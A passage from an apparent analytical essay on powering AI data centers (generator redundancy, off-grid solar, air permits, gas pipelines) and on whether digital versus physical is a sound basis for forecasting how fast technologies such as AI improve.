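| 10 MW | 14 | 140 MW | 99.96% |
| 5 MW | 26 | 130 MW | 99.98% |
| 1 MW | 114 | 114 MW | 99.94% |

Choosing 5 MW units instead of 50 MW units saves 70 MW of equipment, worth about $130 million at $1,850 per kilowatt. Going from 5 MW to 1 MW units saves only another 16 MW and adds 88 machines to maintain.

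The calculation does not hold if one fault can stop every generator. If the gas supply failed 0.2 percent of the time, or about 18 hours a year, adding generators could not raise availability to 99.9 percent. The site would need stored fuel, batteries or a grid connection.

Actual plants with smaller units don't always have less spare capacity. For a 200 MW data center, Pandey and colleagues describe one design with 26 engines of 11 MW, or 286 MW in total, and another with nine turbines of 30 MW, or 270 MW. The operator runs the engines at about 80 percent of full power, which lowers maintenance costs. At the other extreme, a site could rely on a single combined-cycle plant. S&P Global assumes that such a plant is out of service 9 percent of the time, mostly for scheduled maintenance, which would leave the site without power for nearly 33 days a year.

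Off-grid sites also need equipment to keep the power steady. At Colossus 1, the chips' demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wore out the turbines' shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the New Mexico project's fuel cells would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which release stored energy very quickly. The largest existing installation has 58 MW. Sites with small generators still need this shared equipment, and a fault in the controls or switchgear could shut down the whole site.

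Interruptions matter less for training runs, which can resume afterward, than for models serving customers, who notice immediately when a model stops answering. Thomas gives this as one reason so many of the largest on-site plants are for companies that train models.

### Solar with batteries

*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025), by an engineer who led the development of the Cray T3E supercomputer, compares solar panels and batteries to the mass-market chips that took over supercomputing. The comparison is imperfect because solar panels, unlike chips, can't operate at night.

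In December 2024, researchers from Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe published a study of off-grid solar for data centers that train AI models. According to pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024), they found that systems with batteries, gas backup and 44 percent solar were economically viable, and that systems with up to 90 percent solar could be viable for buyers who want to limit their carbon emissions. They identified enough land in the American Southwest for 1,200 GW of such systems.

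The researchers aren't neutral. Scale Microgrids develops this kind of system, and its employee Duncan Campbell co-wrote a later article promoting the idea, *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* (Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). In a forum post, Shadow quotes the study's estimate that a system could be running in about two years. But the quoted estimate allows one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction, which adds up to two to four years unless those stages overlap.

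Cost rises with the solar share because the last hours of demand are the hardest to cover with solar. In an invented example, gas generators cost $25 per megawatt-hour of demand whether they run or not, since the site needs them in bad weather. Their fuel costs $40 per megawatt-hour produced. Solar power costs $40 per megawatt-hour if the site uses it immediately, which can cover 30 percent of demand. It costs $100 if the site stores it in a battery first, which can raise the share to 90 percent. Beyond that it costs $250, because the extra panels and batteries sit idle except in long cloudy periods.

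| Solar share | Average cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| 0% | $65 |
| 30% | $65 |
| 44% | $73 |
| 90% | $101 |
| 99% | $120 |

As solar's share rises from 30 to 90 percent, each additional percentage point adds about 60 cents to the average cost. Above 90 percent, each point adds about $2.10. Batteries can store power from day to night fairly cheaply, but not from summer to winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) treats this seasonal gap as an obstacle and considers storing energy as hydrogen. In Europe, winds are often stronger in winter, and *Technoeconomic Feasibility of Wind and Solar Generation for Off-Grid Hyperscale Data Centres* concludes that combining wind, solar, batteries and gas could lower costs and emissions around London, Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin.

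A nearly all-solar site needs a lot of land. Vernon calculates in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* that a 100 MW data center that gets 1 percent of its electricity from generators needs 526 MW of panels in Yuma, Arizona, and 851 MW in San Antonio. At a typical six acres per megawatt, that is about 3,200 to 5,100 acres. A 1 GW data center would need 50 to 80 square miles, two to three times the area of Manhattan.

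Vernon estimates that the Yuma system would cost about $7,000 per kilowatt of data center capacity after a tax credit. Holbrook and colleagues put off-grid gas plants at about $5,000 per kilowatt, but gas engines would also burn about $300 of fuel per kilowatt each year with gas at $4 per million Btu. On these numbers, solar would make up the difference in about seven years. S&P Global's estimates are much less favorable to solar, at $130 per megawatt-hour against $61 for a combined-cycle gas plant. The estimates disagree partly because they compare solar with different kinds of gas plant. A combined-cycle plant is cheaper, but one ordered now won't be running until the 2030s.

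The largest working data center powered mainly by on-site solar panels and batteries is still very small. Since June 2025, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run it in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric-car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that it was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, equivalent to about 70 hours of downtime a year. The average American grid connection is down for about six hours a year.

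### Air permits

Small generators are easy to install one at a time, but regulators generally consider the emissions of the whole plant. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides usually needs a full review, which can add years. The limit is lower for some kinds of plant, including combined-cycle plants, and in places with polluted air. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would reach 250 tons at about 259 MW if it ran all year, whether it used one large turbine or fifty-two 5 MW engines.

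xAI avoided some of the delay by choosing its location carefully. Its trucked-in turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis drew strong criticism from residents and local officials, though Shelby County later gave them a permit. For Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because they were on trailers and counted as temporary. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

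Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. Federal rules exempt some portable engines that stay at a site for less than a year. But in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule confirming that a federal emission standard covers any turbine that burns at least 10 million BTU of fuel an hour, enough to generate only about 1 MW. Developers who copied xAI's use of mobile turbines may not be able to rely on the same exemption.

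Project Jupiter, Oracle and OpenAI's campus in New Mexico, tried to stay below the threshold by dividing its power plant into an east and a west plant with separate permit applications. The east plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developer promised to run it so that it emitted no more than 248.9. State regulators decided they couldn't practically enforce a limit so close to the threshold, and the developer lowered it to 245 tons. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

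The switch didn't end the dispute. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process, and in September it refused to let the process resume even temporarily. In Ohio, the city of Hilliard appealed the air permit for 73 MW of fuel cells at an Amazon data center. Fuel cells still seem to be the easiest gas option to permit. Nebius chose 328 MW of them for its first American project with Bloom after struggling to get a permit for gas engines in New Jersey.

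### Gas pipelines

Every gas generator also needs a pipeline with enough capacity. Pipelines are lumpy, because a half-built one carries no gas. A single landowner can also force a private developer to change the route. Even a 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, for the utility that will power a Meta data center, should take 19 months from its federal application to its first delivery.

Texas is faster because a pipeline that stays within the state needs only limited federal approval, and some data center developers now build their own. But a nearby pipeline doesn't guarantee enough gas. At Nexus Hubbard, a planned campus in Texas, Holbrook and colleagues found a permit application for 5,230 MW but a gas contract large enough for only about 750 MW of engines.

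Project Jupiter's fuel cells depend on a new pipeline that was due to open on August 15, 2026, but didn't have an approved route on that date. The pipeline company has proposed a new opening date of February 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full supply in mid-2028.

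## Whether digital versus physical is the right division

People often expect digital technologies to improve quickly and physical ones to improve slowly. On that view, AI belongs with software, and the turbines and pipelines that delay data centers are a temporary problem. The best evidence for this division is that past predictions about computing have come true more often than those about most other technologies.

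### How forecasts about computing turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the experts independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

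About 45 percent of the forecasts were judged correct. Albright sorted them into nine fields, including transportation, health, materials, defense and aerospace. In computers and communication about 80 percent were correct, while no other field exceeded about 50 percent. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to home receivers. Two of the four worst concerned human hibernation. The futurist Andy Hines later scored the same list himself and found that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25 percent had come close, so the overall result doesn't depend on one panel.

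Some of the gap between fields probably comes from what Kahn and Wiener chose to predict. Many businesses already had computers in 1967, but nobody had put a person into hibernation. Muehlhauser points out that there was no poll of other experts at the time to show which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. He also notes that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions. If they meant that as a forecast, they were overconfident even about computing.

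*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) later found a similar gap in military technology. Ten senior Army scientists scored 81 predictions from the 1990s about what would exist by 2020, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The 38 informational predictions, about sensing, communication, command and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, and the 43 physical ones, about weapons, vehicles and protection, averaged 0.65. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as correct, 95 percent of the informational predictions and 70 percent of the physical ones were correct, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0044).

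The physical group includes two pairs of contradictory predictions, because authors disagreed about laser weapons and about whether aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns. At least one prediction in each pair had to fail, but leaving out both pairs would raise the physical average only to about 0.67, so this explains little of the gap. A bigger problem is that many of the "physical" predictions were really about electronics, such as missiles that find their own targets.

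A third retrospective doesn't fit the pattern. In 1992 the National Research Council published STAR21, a study of technologies it expected to matter to the US Army. In *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked Army scientists to grade its predictions. Biotechnology, advanced materials, and electronics and sensors each got a B, computer science, AI and robotics together got a C, and manufacturing got a D. The grades are rough, since only two people graded the computing section and Lyons was one of them.

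Computing got a poor grade mainly because the graders also counted what the study had missed. The study failed to anticipate the World Wide Web, wireless communication and search engines, and it underestimated progress in computer memory. Albright's panel judged only the predictions on the list. Kott and Perconti did not count missed technologies either, which they call a profound limitation of their study. Forecasters may be good at naming things computers will do and still overlook the most important ones.

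### Predictable progress and fast progress

A high hit rate doesn't show that a field improved quickly, or that forecasters knew how quickly it would improve. Kay (1998) argues in *the future is not what it used to be* that anyone who had extrapolated past progress from 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics. Computing therefore had both the most accurate predictions and the most underestimated progress.

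In an invented example, a forecaster in 1967 expects two technologies to improve by 10 percent a year and predicts a new product from each by 2000. Each product needs a tenfold improvement, which would take 24 years at that rate, until 1991. The first technology actually improves by 40 percent a year and reaches the target in 1974. The second improves by 5 percent a year and gets there in 2014. The forecaster was wrong by 17 years about one product and 23 years about the other, but a judge in 2000 would mark the first prediction correct and the second wrong, because checking only whether a product exists by a certain date misses the error when progress is faster than expected.

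Stricter scoring removes this advantage. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, generally counts a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. Both products in the example would fail, one for arriving early and the other for arriving late. Of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* that Mullins could check, 12 succeeded.

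Slow change can also be easy to predict. Although populations change much more slowly than most technologies, 41 percent of population forecasts in Mullins's data succeeded, compared with 37 percent of technology forecasts.

Albright attributes computing's high hit rate to trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. Other evidence supports the view that measured trends help. Mullins found that forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those based on expert opinion. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that quantitative methods were more accurate. In their sample, forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but of the nine characteristics they tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically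 significant effect on accuracy.

If digital technologies are easier to predict because forecasters have measured trends for them, the advantage isn't specific to digital technology. Forecasters have had similar trends for solar panels for decades. And a digital product with no steady trend, such as a new kind of office software, shouldn't be especially easy to predict.

### Technologies on the wrong side of the line

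Solar panels and batteries, though physical, have become cheaper faster than almost anything else in the energy industry. Custom software is digital, but IT projects go over budget by 73 percent on average. That figure measures bad budgeting rather than slow improvement, but it still matters to a company that needs a new system by a certain date.

Chips are hard to classify as digital or physical. They are physical objects made in some of the most expensive factories in the world, and most of what people call digital progress depends on them. If they count as physical, then a physical technology has improved faster than nearly any other. They could instead count as digital because they process information, but then the label would no longer depend on what a thing is made of.

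According to the STAR21 review, several digital technologies had disappointed the Army by 2008, including expert systems, automated target recognition and a special computer language for controlling battles. The original study had also underestimated some physical technologies, such as optical components and materials with useful electrical or optical properties. But a digital technology can stall for a long time and then advance very quickly. The reviewers thought the study had expected too much of neural networks, which had found little use in the Army, yet within a few years, with the help of faster chips, neural networks became the basis of modern AI.

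### Other ways to divide technologies

Technologies could instead be divided by unit size, by design complexity combined with customization, or by the length of the design-test cycle, the time between having an idea and finding out whether it works. Small products usually have short cycles, but large projects can too. A frontier training run is very expensive, yet the developer knows within months how good the model is, and can test many ideas on much smaller models first.

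The fourth possibility is that a technology improves quickly if, for physical reasons, it works better when made smaller, as transistors do. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 technologies that became much cheaper or better before anyone produced them commercially. They found that researchers achieved this by creating new materials, changing the production process or making features smaller.

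In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Funk attributes improvements in new kinds of integrated circuits, such as superconducting ones, to smaller dimensions. He says most of the other technologies, including organic solar cells and displays, improved because scientists found materials that made better use of some physical effect. Shrinking is therefore only one way physics can help, and a forecaster who looked only for that would have missed the solar cells.

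These 13 cases are also a problem for theories that rely on repetition. Nobody was selling the products, so growing production can't explain why they improved. A short design-test cycle fits better, because a laboratory can make and test a small sample quickly. But Funk and Magee chose only technologies that had improved, so their study can't show how often this kind of research succeeds.

Researchers have also tried to predict rates of improvement from patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) report in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that the best patent-based predictor is centrality, which is high when a technology's patents occupy important positions in the patent citation network. To make technologies comparable, researchers measure each patent's centrality against its centrality in randomly rearranged networks. The rearranged networks preserve how many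 citations each patent makes and receives, the age of those citations, and how many go to patents in the same field.

Across 30 technologies, average centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the yearly improvement rate, so it accounts for about 64 percent of the variation. That is roughly twice as much as Basnet and Magee's count of words that suggest interference between parts. The comparison slightly favors centrality, because researchers tried several measures on the same technologies and centrality performed best.

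Centrality predicts improvement well, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the divisions. A technology could be central because its parts are easy to combine with other inventions, because engineers can test changes quickly or because many industries use it. The word count tests design complexity more directly. A proper comparison of the theories would measure unit size, complexity, cycle length and centrality for the same technologies and include them all in one regression. No published study appears to have done this for rates of improvement.

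### Eight cases under five schemes

The table applies each scheme to eight cases. "Fast" means that a forecaster using the scheme would expect quick improvement. For the design-test cycle, "fast" means less than a year, "medium" means one to four years and "slow" means more than four years.

| Case | Digital or physical | Unit size | Complexity and customization | Design-test cycle | Gains from shrinking | Record |
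|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast | Slow | Module costs fell about 12% a year |
| Reactor | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Costs rose in some countries and fell modestly in others |
| Chip | Unclear | Fast | Medium | Medium | Fast | Transistor counts doubled about every two years |
| Fab | Slow | Slow | Medium | Medium | Slow | Cost of one fab doubled about every six years after inflation |
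| Large custom IT system | Fast | Slow | Slow | Unclear | Fast | IT projects overran by 73% on average |
| Frontier training run | Fast | Slow | Medium | Fast | Fast | Better models, but a higher cost per run |
| Copy of a model | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Price per token at fixed capability fell at least 1.7-fold a year |
| Gigawatt campus | Slow | Slow | Medium | Medium | Slow | Sites grew quickly, cost trend unknown |

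All five schemes give the same answer for reactors and for copies of a model, so these cases can't show which scheme is best. Solar panels and custom IT systems are better tests, and the digital label is wrong about both. The shrinking scheme is also wrong about both, since it favors products that handle information and so mostly matches the digital label. Its advantage is that it gives a clear answer for chips.

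Unit size predicts the first five cases well, but it may not be why IT projects fail. The most extreme IT overrun was on a very small project, and customization and tightly connected parts can explain failures in projects of any size. These two factors also help explain the gigawatt campus, where repeated halls let builders work faster than its size would suggest.

The schemes differ most on the training run because it is very large but gives results quickly. So far, models have improved rapidly while the largest runs have become more expensive, which partly supports each scheme.

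In these eight cases, unit size predicts outcomes better than the digital label does, and so does complexity combined with customization. The evidence is weak because there are so few cases, and several were chosen because they cross the line between digital and physical. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows how the technologies turned out, which can bias judgments such as rating a fab "medium". The last column mixes costs, performance and overruns, so counting each scheme's correct answers would suggest more precision than the table supports.

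### Forecasting AI by layer

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses as a guide to a new one. Treating AI as a single digital technology puts all of it in one class, even though its layers resemble very different kinds of past cases. Earlier accelerators are a sensible class for forecasting the price-performance of the next one. Past data centers, grid connections and gas pipelines are a better class for forecasting when a data center campus will open. A bank that wants a model to process loan applications is doing something much closer to a custom IT project than to buying chips.

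A forecaster who splits AI into layers also has to decide how much each layer matters, and this depends on the question. For the price of a service, each layer's share of the cost is a natural weight. For an opening date, the site can't open until the last necessary layer is ready, so averaging makes no sense. Suppose the chips, the building and the power supply each have an 80 percent chance of being ready on time. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are ready is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so a forecaster who looked at only one layer would be far too confident.

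The other thing to decide is how easily one layer can replace another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two layers each account for $50 of a $100 service. The price of one falls by 90% and the price of the other doesn't change.

| How far the cheap layer can replace the expensive one | New cost | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $55 | 45% |
| Partly, so that each layer keeps half of total spending | $32 | 68% |
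| Completely | $10 | 90% |

In the middle case, the new cost is $100 · √(0.1 · 1). The forecasts for the individual layers are the same in all three rows, so the costs differ only because of the assumption about substitution.

In the model of McNerney and colleagues, the part that improves slowest eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves, because no other part can take its place. Engineers can replace a forklift with a conveyor belt, but something still has to move the box. The model fits a data center that can't run without electricity well, but it fits less well when a developer with too few chips finds a way to do the same work with half as many.

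### Whether software can make up for slow physical layers

The possibility of doing more with the same hardware is the best argument for keeping the digital label. For a task of fixed difficulty,

cost of a task = computing needed for the task × cost of a unit of computing

Better algorithms reduce the first factor, while chips, buildings and power all affect the second. Because the two multiply, an algorithm that needs a third of the computing also needs a third of the chips, floor space and electricity. Software therefore reduces the need for every physical layer at once, without having to replace any particular one.

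If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a data center with no additional power could do about nine times as many tasks of the same kind after two years. Even if the cost of every physical input doubled in that time, the cost of each task would fall by a factor of 4.5. Someone who classified AI as digital and expected the price of existing capabilities to keep falling quickly would be right, despite delays in getting turbines.

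The argument is weaker for questions about how much AI the world will have. When tasks get cheaper, people ask for more of them and for harder ones. Suppose each 1 percent cut in price raises use by about 1.5 percent. If better software cut both the computing per task and the price to a third, use would grow by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2. Total demand for computing would then rise by 73 percent, which would worsen the shortage of power.

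Software progress may also depend on the physical layers. Researchers find better algorithms partly by training models to test them, so a developer short of chips or power can run fewer experiments. How much this matters is uncertain, because many ideas can be tested on small models, and scarcity gives researchers a reason to look for efficient methods.

Comparing developers that are short of power with similar ones that aren't could test the argument. If software can make up for slow construction, both groups should cut the price of a given capability at about the same pace. If it can't, the developers short of power should fall behind, first on the largest training runs and then on the number of customers they can serve.

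Neither result would settle how quickly firms will put AI to use, because adapting a model to each company is digital but customized work, and cheaper computing does little to speed it up.
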